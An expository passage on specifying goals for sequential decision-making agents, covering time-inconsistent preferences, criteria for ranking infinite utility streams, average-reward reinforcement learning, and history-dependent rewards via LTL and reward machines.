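Agents can also become inconsistent by combining goals that are each perfectly consistent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its value for play and its value for work:

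| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Today, the agent values playing now at 0.5 and working now at only 0.3, but it values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27. The next day, the values for playing and working now are again 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent plays and plans to start work the day after. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

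### Six premises that cannot all hold

Pitis proves that the problem is general. His theorem concerns prospects, which are what follows from a given state under a given policy. It uses these premises:

- Expected utility: the preferences of each objective, and the combined preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Dynamic consistency: the ranking of ways to continue after an action is the same before the action as after it.
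- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so are the combined preferences.
- Unrestricted domain: the method of combining has to work for all objectives that satisfy the first two premises, including objectives with different discount factors.
- Sensitivity: every objective makes some difference to the combined preferences.
- History independence: the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on how the agent reached the present state.

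Pitis does not list history independence among his axioms, but he explains that the proof relies on it.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under expected utility and Pareto indifference, the combined value is a weighted sum of the values for each objective, plus a constant. History independence keeps the weights the same at every step, and dynamic consistency gives the combined preferences their own discount factor, γ_Σ.

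Suppose two ways of continuing from tomorrow are equally good for work but differ by 1 for play. If play has weight w, their combined values tomorrow differ by w. Seen from today, the difference is γ_Σ·w if we discount the combined value, and 0.5·w if we discount play and then combine, so γ_Σ must be 0.5. By the same reasoning, two continuations that are equally good for play but differ for work require γ_Σ to be 0.9, which is a contradiction. Letting γ_Σ vary with the state and action, as in Pitis's earlier example of the cliff paths, doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument applies to each state and action separately.

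It is unclear which premise to reject. Rejecting dynamic consistency allows the procrastinator's behavior again, and without sensitivity the agent may ignore work or play altogether. Rejecting expected utility seems irrelevant, because the procrastinator faces no uncertainty.

A designer could restrict the domain to objectives with equal discount factors. Pitis raises the possibility that there is an objectively correct time preference, which the designer could impose on everyone. But there is no reason to expect a married couple to be equally patient, and if they weren't, a household robot serving them would have to override at least one spouse's time preference.

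Giving up Pareto indifference would let the agent apply a single rate to everything. But in the example, play then earns 0.5 per step and work earns 0.3, discounted at the same rate, so the agent plays forever whatever the rate is. If the designer doubles the weight of work, the agent works forever. No choice of weights makes playing once and then working better than both always playing and always working.

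Pitis gives up history independence, which seems the least harmful choice. Someone who has already spent a day playing has a reason to work today that someone on their first day lacks. Economists who study group decisions face a similar choice. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal reply to work suggesting that group preferences are almost always inconsistent unless one member dictates them. They show that group preferences can be consistent if they need not be time invariant, and argue that time invariance is often undesirable for a group.

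### One extra number for each objective

If preferences can depend on history, the agent needs some record of it. Recording everything would be expensive, but Pitis shows that one number per objective is enough. Each number yᵢ starts at 1, and after every step the agent updates it by the rule

yᵢ ← yᵢ · γᵢ/γ_Σ

Objective i then has weight wᵢ·yᵢ, where wᵢ is its original weight. Adding these numbers to the state makes the combined reward depend only on the state.

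If the procrastinator's γ_Σ is 0.9, then after the first step the weight on play is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and the weight on work is still 1. Play is now worth 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 and work 0.3, so the agent works. After two steps play is worth 0.15, and the agent never returns to it. If every discount factor is constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent only needs to count steps.

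An agent with an unknown hazard stays consistent by making the same update. It multiplies the probability of each possible hazard by the chance of surviving a step under that hazard, just as Pitis's agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor.

The theorem does not determine γ_Σ. Pitis suggests options including the highest individual discount factor, but regards the choice as a value judgement and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

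A more serious drawback is that the preferences of the first step govern the whole run. The agent gives up play for good because play counted for little when seen from the first day. If the steps stand for generations, later ones must carry out the wishes of the first. Pitis therefore proposes to sacrifice a little consistency. The agent could reset its numbers to 1 every N steps, or it could gradually discount the past, by mixing the updated numbers with the current weights:

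yᵢ ← η · (yᵢ · γᵢ/γ_Σ) + (1 − η) · (current weight of objective i)

With η = 1 the first step stays in charge, and with η = 0 every step acts on its own preferences.

Pitis tests this on a procrastinating agent whose tastes change over the first ten steps, until it values only occasional play. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its preferences at the first step. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105 by those same preferences. With η = 0, it plays for the first five steps before settling into the same pattern, which is worth 2.635. The agent at the first step can therefore give up most of its control over the distant future and lose little value, because it discounts that future.

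### Commitment, anticipation or a single rate

An agent that expects to change its mind can try to restrict its own future choices, which Strotz calls precommitment. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. At step 0, the agent that chooses between 10 and 15 would give up as much as 0.24 units to make sure that it waits for the 15. By step 10 it would give up as much as 5 units to get out of the commitment, so the commitment has to be hard to undo.

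Strotz thinks uncertainty about their future wants and opportunities keeps people from committing themselves more often. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, makes the same point about public planning. People judged American energy policy by different standards in 1973 than in 1953, giving more weight to the environment. A committee that treats its present preferences as final may make commitments that look disastrous later. Witsenhausen notes that planners sometimes choose an option that is worse by their present standards because it is easier to adjust. Precommitment works best when the agent can predict exactly how its preferences will change and has good reason to favor the earlier ones.

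An agent that cannot commit to a plan can still take its later choices into account when it acts. Strotz calls this consistent planning, and *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes the result as a second-best policy. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 or continue. If it continues, it gets 1 at step 1 and then chooses between 3 at step 2, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1 it weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8, continuing and taking the 3 at step 2 is worth 5, and continuing to step 3 is worth 9. It prefers the last plan. But at step 2 it will weight the remaining steps by 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 immediately, which is then worth 9, rather than wait, which is worth 6. Continuing is therefore worth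 only 5 at step 1, and the agent should take the 4, which is worth 8.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a policy the agent has no reason to depart from at any single step, but there may be several. With the two-step window and the rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, one such policy is to stop at odd steps and another is to stop at even steps. An agent that expects to wait at the next step gains nothing by waiting now, so it stops. If it expects to stop at the next step, it waits. The two policies lead to different rewards, which Lattimore and Hutter see as another reason to choose consistent weights from the start.

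Anticipation may not help the procrastinator. If the run has a last step, the agent will play then, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. It can't change this at the step before, so it plays then too, and so on back to the start. In an endless run it can do better with a rule such as "play once, then work, but if I ever play again, play forever". At every later step, working is worth 3.00 and breaking the rule only 1.00, so the agent keeps working. But playing forever is also a stable policy, and the theory has no criterion for choosing between the two.

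The simplest response is to use a single constant rate. Strotz supposed that most people are born with a bias towards the present, and that parents and society teach them to discount at a constant rate. He could not say which constant they should learn. For an agent with one objective, a designer can simply choose γ and avoid the whole problem. For an agent with several objectives that have different rates, this changes what the agent does. Here is how the procrastinator fares under each response, valued by its preferences at the first step:

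| How the agent decides | What it does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Plans afresh at every step | Plays forever | 1.00 |
| Uses one rate for both objectives | Plays forever | 1.00 |
| Uses one rate and doubles the weight of work | Works forever | 3.00 |
| Resets Pitis's numbers every 30 steps | Plays every 30th step, otherwise works | 3.19 |
| Commits at the start, or never resets the numbers | Plays once, then works forever | 3.20 |

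The ranking depends on whose preferences count. At the second step, an agent that keeps to the best plan gets 3.00 by its original weights, when it could have 3.20 by playing once more. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of different individuals, and doubted that respect for people's choices could settle which of these individuals should decide. He suggested trusting people's decisions about the future as long as it starts a couple of years away, because no option is then close enough to tempt them.

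## Comparing endless runs without discounting

A constant discount factor of γ = 1 gives every step the same weight and also keeps plans consistent. The value of a run is then the sum of its utilities, but this sum is infinite for both the factory agent that earns 1 at every step and the one that earns 2, so it cannot rank them. A run of 1, −1, 1, −1, … has no total because its running total alternates between 1 and 0.

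In 1928, Frank Ramsey, who rejected discounting on ethical grounds, found a partial way to compare endless runs without it. As Chichilnisky and colleagues describe it, he subtracted the highest attainable utility from each step's utility and added up the differences. If the highest utility is 2, an agent that earns 1 for three steps and 2 from then on scores −3, while one that earns 0 for two steps and then 2 scores −4. But the total is finite only if a run approaches the maximum quickly enough. Earning 1 forever and earning 1.5 forever both total minus infinity, so the method cannot rank them.

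### Six pairs of runs

Later criteria compare two runs directly instead of giving each a total. Suppose run A has utilities x₁, x₂, x₃, … and run B has y₁, y₂, y₃, …, and let

Dₙ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) − (y₁ + … + yₙ)

be A's lead after n steps. (If chance is involved, expected utilities take the place of utilities.)

- Average criterion: A is better if Dₙ/n eventually stays above some positive number. If Dₙ/n approaches 0, the runs tie.
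- Overtaking, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965: A is better if Dₙ is positive at every step after some point.
- Catching up, David Gale's variant of 1967: A is at least as good if Dₙ eventually stays above −ε, for every positive ε however small.
- Blackwell's criterion: A is better if it has the higher discounted sum for every γ close enough to 1.

The table shows which run each criterion prefers. A dash means that it does not rank the pair.

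| Run A | Run B | Average | Overtaking | Catching up | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, … | A | A | A | A |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | tie | A | A | A |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 0, … | tie | – | tie | A |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | tie | – | A | A |
| 2, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, … | 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, … | tie | – | – | A |
| 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, … | ½, ½, ½, … | – | – | – | – |

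The average is 0 for both 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 0, 0, … because any fixed lead, whether 1 or a million, shrinks to zero as it is divided by more and more steps.

When two runs differ only in whether a utility of 1 comes at the first step or the second, Blackwell's criterion prefers the earlier 1, since 1 is greater than γ for every γ below 1. So some impatience remains however close γ gets to 1. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) lists this criterion among those that treat all times equally, but this example shows that it does not. Jonsson and Voorneveld's (2018) version of the criterion avoids the problem by using the limit of the difference between the discounted sums as γ approaches 1. Here the difference is 1 − γ, which approaches 0, so the runs tie.

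In the fifth pair, A leads by 2 after every odd step and trails by 1 after every even step, so neither run stays ahead. The difference between the discounted sums is (2 − γ)/(1 + γ), which approaches ½ as γ approaches 1. This limit is the midpoint between a lead of 2 and a deficit of 1. In the last pair, A's running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Discounting does not settle this comparison either, because the preferred run keeps changing as γ approaches 1.

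Overtaking and catching up can also give different rankings when one run's lead shrinks toward zero. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, compares 1, 0, 0, … with ½, ¼, ⅛, …. Both add up to 1, but the first run's running total is ahead at every step. Overtaking therefore ranks the first run higher, which Lauwers regards as a type of impatience, while catching up ranks the two equally.

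### The ever-better wine

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the puzzle. Suppose the wine is worth t + 1 if the agent drinks it at step t, counting from 0, and nothing else in the run has any value.

Whatever step the agent picks for drinking the wine, the next one is better by 1. The overtaking, catching-up and Blackwell criteria all rank the later step higher, so under them no time is best. An agent that waits as long as waiting is better never drinks the wine and gets 0, which is worse than drinking it at once. Under the average criterion, all dates are equally good, and so is never drinking, because one drink adds nothing to the average over an endless run.

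Discounting produces an answer. Drinking at step t is now worth (t + 1)·γᵗ, and waiting one more step multiplies this by

γ · (t + 2)/(t + 1)

With γ = 0.9, this factor is above 1 until step 8, where it is exactly 0.9 × 10/9 = 1, so steps 8 and 9 tie for best at 3.87. With γ = 0.99, steps 98 and 99 tie at 36.97, and with γ = 0.999, steps 998 and 999 tie. Nothing about the wine favours any of these dates, so the discount factor alone determines which is best.

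The wine's age is part of the state and has no upper limit, so raising γ does not make the agent settle on a date, although it would in a problem with finitely many states.

Such wine does not exist, but more ordinary problems have the same structure. One is Gale's problem of dividing a cake over endless time, which Chichilnisky and colleagues think none of the undiscounted criteria handles satisfactorily. Suppose eating an amount c in one step is worth √c. Dividing one cake equally over n steps is then worth n × √(1/n) = √n, so spreading it over more steps always increases the total. But if the run is endless, the only possible equal share is zero, which is worth nothing.

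Discounting can go wrong in such cases too. In an example from Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, generations share a forest. They can cut it at a sustainable rate, which gives each generation a utility of 0.25 forever. Or n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, the next n can cut at full capacity and get 1 each, and every generation after that gets 0. If we scale the discount weights to add up to 1, the second plan is worth

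(0.1 + γⁿ) · (1 − γⁿ)

This reaches 0.3025 when γⁿ is 0.45, which is more than 0.25. With γ = 0.99, the best n is 79, and the forest is gone after 158 generations. With γ = 0.999, the best n is 798, and the forest lasts 1,596 generations. For any particular n, the sustainable plan scores higher if γ is high enough, but at that same γ some longer plan for destroying the forest scores higher still. The average, overtaking and Blackwell's criterion all rank the sustainable plan above all the others.

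### Limits on treating every step alike

A ranking of all endless runs that never favoured earlier steps would make discounting unnecessary. Economists have looked for one since the 1960s. They usually want it to satisfy these conditions:

- Completeness: it ranks every pair of runs, possibly as a tie, and the rankings are transitive.
- Equal treatment: swapping the utilities of two steps makes a run neither better nor worse.
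- Sensitivity: raising the utility of at least one step and lowering none makes a run better.
- Continuity: if runs that are all exactly as good as A come ever closer to some other run, at all steps at once, then that run is as good as A too.

*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) showed that no ranking satisfies all four, a result Diamond credited to Menahem Yaari. Suppose the utilities in a run include every fraction from 0 to 1. Eleven of its steps, with utilities 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, can exchange utilities so that the step with 0 gets 1 and each of the other ten drops by 0.1. Under equal treatment, the new run is exactly as good as the old one. Doing the same with hundredths raises the 0 to 1 and lowers a hundred other steps by 0.01 each. As the fractions get finer, the losses shrink towards zero, and in the limit one step has gained 1 and no step has lost anything.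 By continuity this limit is as good as the original run, but by sensitivity it is better.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no formula that gives each run a real number can satisfy both equal treatment and sensitivity, even without continuity, which seems the easiest condition to give up. In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007), Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero extended this to overtaking by showing that no such formula agrees with all of its rankings. A designer therefore cannot express overtaking by assigning a utility to each endless run.

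The remaining option is to rank runs without assigning them numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some ranking satisfies the first three conditions, but his proof does not construct one. It relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many arbitrary choices without giving a rule for making them.

Zame shows that this is unavoidable. His argument is easiest to follow for runs of 0s and 1s. Tossing a fair coin for each step of each run produces two random runs. Under equal treatment, reordering finitely many steps never changes which run is better, so by a theorem in probability, the event that the first run is better has probability 0 or 1. The second run is equally likely to be better, and they can't both be better, so the probability is 0 and the two runs almost certainly tie. Some fixed run therefore ties with almost every random run. Reversing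 the first coin of a random run gives a run that is just as random, so it also almost certainly ties with the fixed run, and hence with the original run. But one of the two has an extra 1, so by sensitivity they cannot tie.

The problem disappears because the set of pairs in which one run beats the other is so irregular that it has no probability. The axioms that suffice for nearly all of economics and classical analysis are not enough to prove that such sets exist, and therefore not enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Zame also shows that even with the axiom of choice, nobody can define a ranking explicitly and prove that it meets the three conditions.

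Lauwers independently reached a similar conclusion using a weaker sensitivity condition, which requires the ranking to respond only when infinitely many steps improve. He also describes a method of completing the ranking through arbitrary choices. In the fifth pair of runs, A leads after odd steps and B after even ones, so one could declare that only the odd steps matter, which makes A better. The method requires such a choice for every way of splitting the steps into two infinite sets, and all the choices must be consistent with each other. The axiom of choice guarantees that a consistent set of choices exists, but nobody can write one down.

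Zame wrongly claimed that any ranking with equal treatment must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. In their correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that some complete rankings of this kind have strict preferences between almost all pairs. They confirm his other theorems, so these rankings can't be written down either.

At least one of these requirements must therefore be dropped. Lauwers would rather give up completeness, since a criterion that doesn't rank the hard cases leaves options open. Chichilnisky and colleagues warn that this can make an agent's behaviour unpredictable even without uncertainty, because several incomparable plans may remain and nothing determines which one the agent follows.

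If we give up sensitivity, we can compare runs by their average utility. Scoring each run by the lowest level to which its running average keeps returning gives every run a number and satisfies equal treatment and continuity. But the run 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … then ties with 0, 0, 0, …, although it is better at every step. Discounting keeps everything except equal treatment. So does a compromise by Graciela Chichilnisky, which adds to the discounted sum a term for the level that utilities approach in the long run. In the forest example, the sustainable plan wins under this compromise if the discounted sum gets less than about 83% of the weight and the long-run level gets the rest. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) also lists criteria that use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities, and criteria that focus on the worst-off.

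Designers can also choose to rank fewer runs, an option that is less attractive to philosophers. If every run they rank eventually repeats a cycle, Jonsson and Voorneveld's version of Blackwell's criterion satisfies completeness, equal treatment and sensitivity. A machine with finitely many states, no randomness and a policy that depends only on the present state produces only runs of this kind.

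### Utility per step

The average criterion is most appealing for continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. What happens in the first hour hardly matters if the agent will run for years.

Under fairly mild conditions, an agent that follows a fixed policy spends a stable share of its time in each state, wherever it starts. If d(s) is the share for state s, the average utility per step is

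ū = Σ d(s) · u(s)

The earlier machine earns 1 when it works, breaks with probability 0.1 per step and recovers with probability 0.5. In the long run, breakdowns and recoveries must balance, so it works 5/6 of the time (5/6 × 0.1 = 1/6 × 0.5) and its average utility is about 0.833.

Discounted values lead to the same number if we weight them by the same shares:

Σ d(s) · V(s) = ū / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the discounted values were 8.59 for a working machine and 7.03 for a broken one. Weighted by the long-run shares, 5/6 and 1/6, they average 8.33, which is ū/(1 − γ) = 0.833/0.1. The same formula holds for any γ < 1. If the starting state is drawn according to the long-run shares, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected utility is ū at every step and the discounted sum is ū·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ū/(1 − γ). Ranking policies by this weighted value therefore gives the same order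 for every discount factor.

An agent that maximises the average still needs to know which states are promising. Instead of V, it can use relative values h, which satisfy

h(s) = u(s) − ū + Σ P(s′ | s) · h(s′)

Only differences in h matter, because adding a constant to every h leaves the equation true. For the machine, h is 1.67 higher when it works than when it is broken, so a breakdown loses a total of 1.67 in utility over the whole future, without discounting. This loss does not change the average, so a designer can use relative values to choose between policies with equal averages.

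### Is discounting a well-defined goal?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff et al., 2019) argues that designers should not discount at all in continuing tasks. A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy always exists when the agent can use any policy. But real problems have too many states for a table with one action per state, so agents use function approximation, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. There may be no policy among these that is best from every state.

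For example, suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall whatever it does. Mopping earns 1 in the kitchen and nothing in the hall. Vacuuming earns nothing in the kitchen and 1.05 in the hall. The robot should mop the kitchen and vacuum the hall, but its controller is too simple to tell the rooms apart, so it must always mop or always vacuum. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | From the kitchen | From the hall | Average per step |
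|---|---|---|---|
| Always mop | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.5 |
| Always vacuum | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Each policy is better from a different starting room, so neither is optimal in the usual sense. Vacuuming has the higher average. The robot spends half its time in each room, and weighting the discounted values from the two rooms equally gives 5 for mopping and 5.25 for vacuuming, which are the averages divided by 0.1.

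Naik and colleagues explain that an agent that maximises discounted value may not maximise the average, depending on γ. Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the present state, rather than maximising the weighted value over all states. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes return to the start after five steps, going right earns 0.4 per step and going left earns 0.2. But the agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above 0.841.

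The obvious reply to the title's claim is that the designer can rank policies by their discounted value from the starting state, which is a well-defined optimisation problem. If the robot starts in the kitchen, always mopping has the higher value, 5.26 to 4.97. Naik and colleagues object that this ranking gives too much importance to the beginning of an agent's life and to states it may never visit again.

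Naik and colleagues' objection is convincing if the designer cares equally about every step and discounts only for convenience. But if the discount is part of the goal, early steps should count for more. For example, a robot that may break down permanently is more likely to reach its early hours than its later ones. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which covers discounted, average and episodic goals, supports this view because it treats the discount as part of the preferences. So the title of Naik and colleagues' paper is too strong, though they are right that a designer should not discount merely to keep the sum finite.

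Raising γ towards 1 until the agent's policy maximises the average is difficult because the necessary γ is hard to know in advance and, as Naik and colleagues add, most algorithms become less stable as γ rises. The choice between left and right shows one reason for the instability. At γ = 0.9, going left once by mistake loses about 10% of the value of the best policy. At γ = 0.999 it loses only 0.25%, so a network has to estimate values much more precisely to rank right above left.

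The average ignores any loss that happens only once, however large. An agent that maximises it has no reason to start work now instead of in a million steps, as long as it starts eventually. The average also depends on the starting state if some moves are irreversible. If a door can lock the cleaning robot into either of two wings for good, one policy may have the higher average in the east wing and another in the west. If the robot must use the same policy in both, then no policy is best from every starting state, which is the same problem that Naik and colleagues found with discounting.

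The debate has changed little since 2019. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the case against discounting in continuing tasks, but acknowledges that discounted methods are still widely used. It grants that raising γ works particularly well when the best action is clearly better than the others, but warns that these differences can collapse over long horizons. It recommends average reward as the more principled choice, including for goals stated in logic. Georgiev and colleagues also wrote in 2026 that an arbitrary discount factor has little meaning in engineering, though their remedy works only for tasks that end.

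Average-reward methods have been available since the 1990s. Naik and colleagues mention one that is proven to converge and resembles Q-learning, a standard way of learning the value of each action. They also list what was still missing in 2019, including better ways to learn from several steps at once and from data collected under a different policy.

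## Utilities for whole runs and states that carry memory

On an endless run, a single event has no effect on the average utility, and a late enough event has almost no effect on the discounted sum. A designer who cares about such events can instead assign utilities to whole runs, the approach Wooldridge prefers.

### Tasks as conditions on runs

The simplest run utilities take only two values, 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge calls these predicate task specifications and gives three ways to judge an agent by them. The pessimistic test requires success on every run the agent might produce, the optimistic test requires success on at least one, and the third measure is the probability of success. The agent that makes five fixed moves on the slippery grid fails the pessimistic test, passes the optimistic one, and succeeds with probability 0.32776.

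Achievement and maintenance tasks are both of this kind. Wooldridge compares them to a game against the environment. The agent wins an achievement task if it can force the environment into a goal state, and a maintenance task if it can keep the environment out of bad states.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation that computer scientists first used to check whether systems behave correctly, can express both kinds of task and many others. F p means that p is eventually true, G p that it is always true, and X p that it is true at the next step. The formula p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen at some point. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The first three examples below come from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), and the last from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular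 Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024).

| Goal | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | F goal | A car eventually gets to its goal |
| Maintain | G up | A cart keeps a pole upright |
| Reach and stay | F G up | A pendulum swings up and, from some point on, stays up |
| Visit again and again | G F door | A patrol robot always returns to a door |
| Reach while avoiding | (¬flood) U charger | A robot gets to its charger without entering a flooded room on the way |
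| Visit exactly once | (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p) | A car stops at a petrol station once and never again |

A robot that alternates forever between the door and the yard satisfies G F door but not F G door. The two formulas differ only on endless runs. On a run with a last step, both mean that the robot is at the door at the end, as Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*.

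### Any run utility as a sum of rewards

For finite runs, a designer can reproduce any run utility with the history-dependent reward that Bowling and colleagues define for a step t after a history h:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Over a run of three steps, these rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)] = u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(ε)

where ε is the empty history. Everything in between cancels. The total differs from the utility of the run only by the constant u(ε), so it ranks all runs correctly.

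If the designer redefines the state to include the whole history, the rewards depend only on the state and the step, so they are Markov. The relief agent from earlier, which has to supply two villages in two trips, then earns 0 for its first trip and 1 for its second if that trip goes to the other village. In Wooldridge's environments, the response may depend on the entire run, and the same redefinition turns these environments into MDPs.

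Storing the whole history in each state creates an enormous number of states. Even on a reliable floor, an agent with four actions can make 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different sequences of 20 moves, and each sequence leads to a different state. Because the history grows with every move, no state occurs twice in the same run. An agent that learns a separate value for every state would almost always be in a state it has never seen before.

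The conversion also fails for some goals on endless runs. No finite history is enough to determine whether the patrol robot will keep returning to the door forever, so there is no step at which the robot has succeeded and could receive its reward.

### Keeping only what matters

A much smaller record is often enough. According to *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), the main question in this area is how to add as little as possible to the state, because most methods for solving an MDP slow down as the number of states grows.

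No Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction when the state is only the agent's position. Adding the direction of the first move to the state is enough to make the task expressible. In a grid of eleven cells, this gives at most 1 + 11 × 4 = 45 states, however long the run lasts. The designer gives a reward of −1 for any move that departs from the recorded direction and 0 for every other move. All four directions are acceptable at the start and exactly one afterwards, so the designer can list the acceptable actions for each state separately, as Skalse and Abate's condition requires.

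For the Tileworld ratio, two counters are enough: F for the holes the agent has filled and H for the holes that have appeared. Counting the ratio as 0 before the first hole, the rewards are

- 1/H when the agent fills a hole
- F/(H + 1) − F/H = −F/(H(H + 1)) when another hole appears

If a hole appears and the agent fills it, then another appears and the agent fills that too, the rewards for the four events are 0, 1, −½ and ½, which add up to the correct ratio of 1. If at most 40 holes can appear, the counters have 861 possible combinations, so they multiply the number of states by at most 861.

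The designer must not discount these rewards. An agent that fills the first of two holes and misses the second earns 0, 1, −½ and 0, while one that misses the first and fills the second earns 0, 0, 0 and ½. Both have a ratio of ½, but discounting with γ = 0.9 gives them scores of 0.50 and 0.36.

The agent needs to record more than the current ratio. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a general test for how much a state can leave out when the number of steps is limited. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whatever plan follows, and remain equivalent after any further step they share. Histories with one hole filled out of two and with two filled out of four fail this test. Their ratios are equal now, but one more hole, if filled, would raise them to 2/3 and 3/5. Haskell proves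 that merging histories whenever the test allows gives the smallest record from which one can still evaluate plans step by step.

Economists use the same device to model habits. A person who is used to a high standard of living may enjoy a given level of consumption less than someone who is not, so the utility of consumption today depends on the past. *Utility Function and Optimum Consumption in the models with Habit Formation* (2009) describes an approach that Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal proposed in 1973, which compares consumption now with a weighted total of past consumption

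z(t) = ∫ e^(−a(t−τ)) · c(τ) dτ

where c(τ) is consumption at an earlier time τ, and a sets how quickly old consumption loses weight. This total, the habit stock, discounts the past in the way that γ discounts the future. Nobody needs a diary to keep track of it, because in a version with separate steps the new stock is just a fraction of the old stock plus the latest consumption. Once the stock is part of the state, utility depends only on the state and the present choice.

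Some models go further and use only the previous period as memory, for example by dividing current consumption by the previous period's. This approach can rank one patient's improving health scores of 1, 2, 3 above another's declining scores of 3, 2, 1, which neither the four simple rules nor discounting could do. If each day's utility is the score divided by the previous day's score, and both patients start from a score of 2, the improving run totals 0.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 4 and the declining run totals 1.5 + 0.67 + 0.5 = 2.67. The improving run still has the higher total with γ = 0.9.

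### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) provides a standard way to write down such a record. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when certain events happen in the environment. Its internal state determines which rewards the agent receives.

The machine for moving in one direction has five internal states: "no move yet", "left", "right", "up" and "down". The first move takes it out of "no move yet", and it never changes state again. In "left", a move to the left earns 0 and any other move earns −1. The rewards are Markov when the environment's state includes both the agent's position and the machine's internal state.

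In Toro Icarte and colleagues' example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state where nothing earns a reward. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to another state, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the run in either state.

A reward machine also offsets some of the additional experience that the extra states require. Because the agent can see the machine's rules, it can work out what the same move would have earned in every other internal state. A single move to the left provides experience for all five states of the direction machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that using the structure of the rewards in ways like this helped agents learn from fewer samples.

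A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, so it cannot count without limit. A machine with 861 states can handle a Tileworld with up to 40 holes, but no reward machine can handle every number of holes. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) removes this limit by adding counters that the machine can raise and lower. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds memory and variables, which also means designers need not write a separate transition for every possible number. It does not establish exactly which goals its machines can express.

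### Whether memory answers the objection

These constructions show that every utility over finite runs has an equivalent utility on states, provided the states record enough of the run so far. A proof that a run utility has no such equivalent therefore applies only to a particular description of the states.

This reply fits poorly with Wooldridge's definitions, though. He defines the environment's states as a finite set of instantaneous conditions, but a history spans time, and there are infinitely many histories if runs can be arbitrarily long. A designer could instead keep the record in the agent. Wooldridge's slides describe agents that update an internal state after every observation, and that state could hold the Tileworld counters.

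But he wrote only that a long-term view is difficult to specify with state utilities, and the Tileworld example supports him. Few people would guess that a new hole should have a utility of −F/(H(H + 1)). We found it by starting from the ratio, which is a utility on runs, and working out how much each event changes it. The designer took the long-term view when writing the ratio, and the state utilities just divide the ratio into changes at each step.

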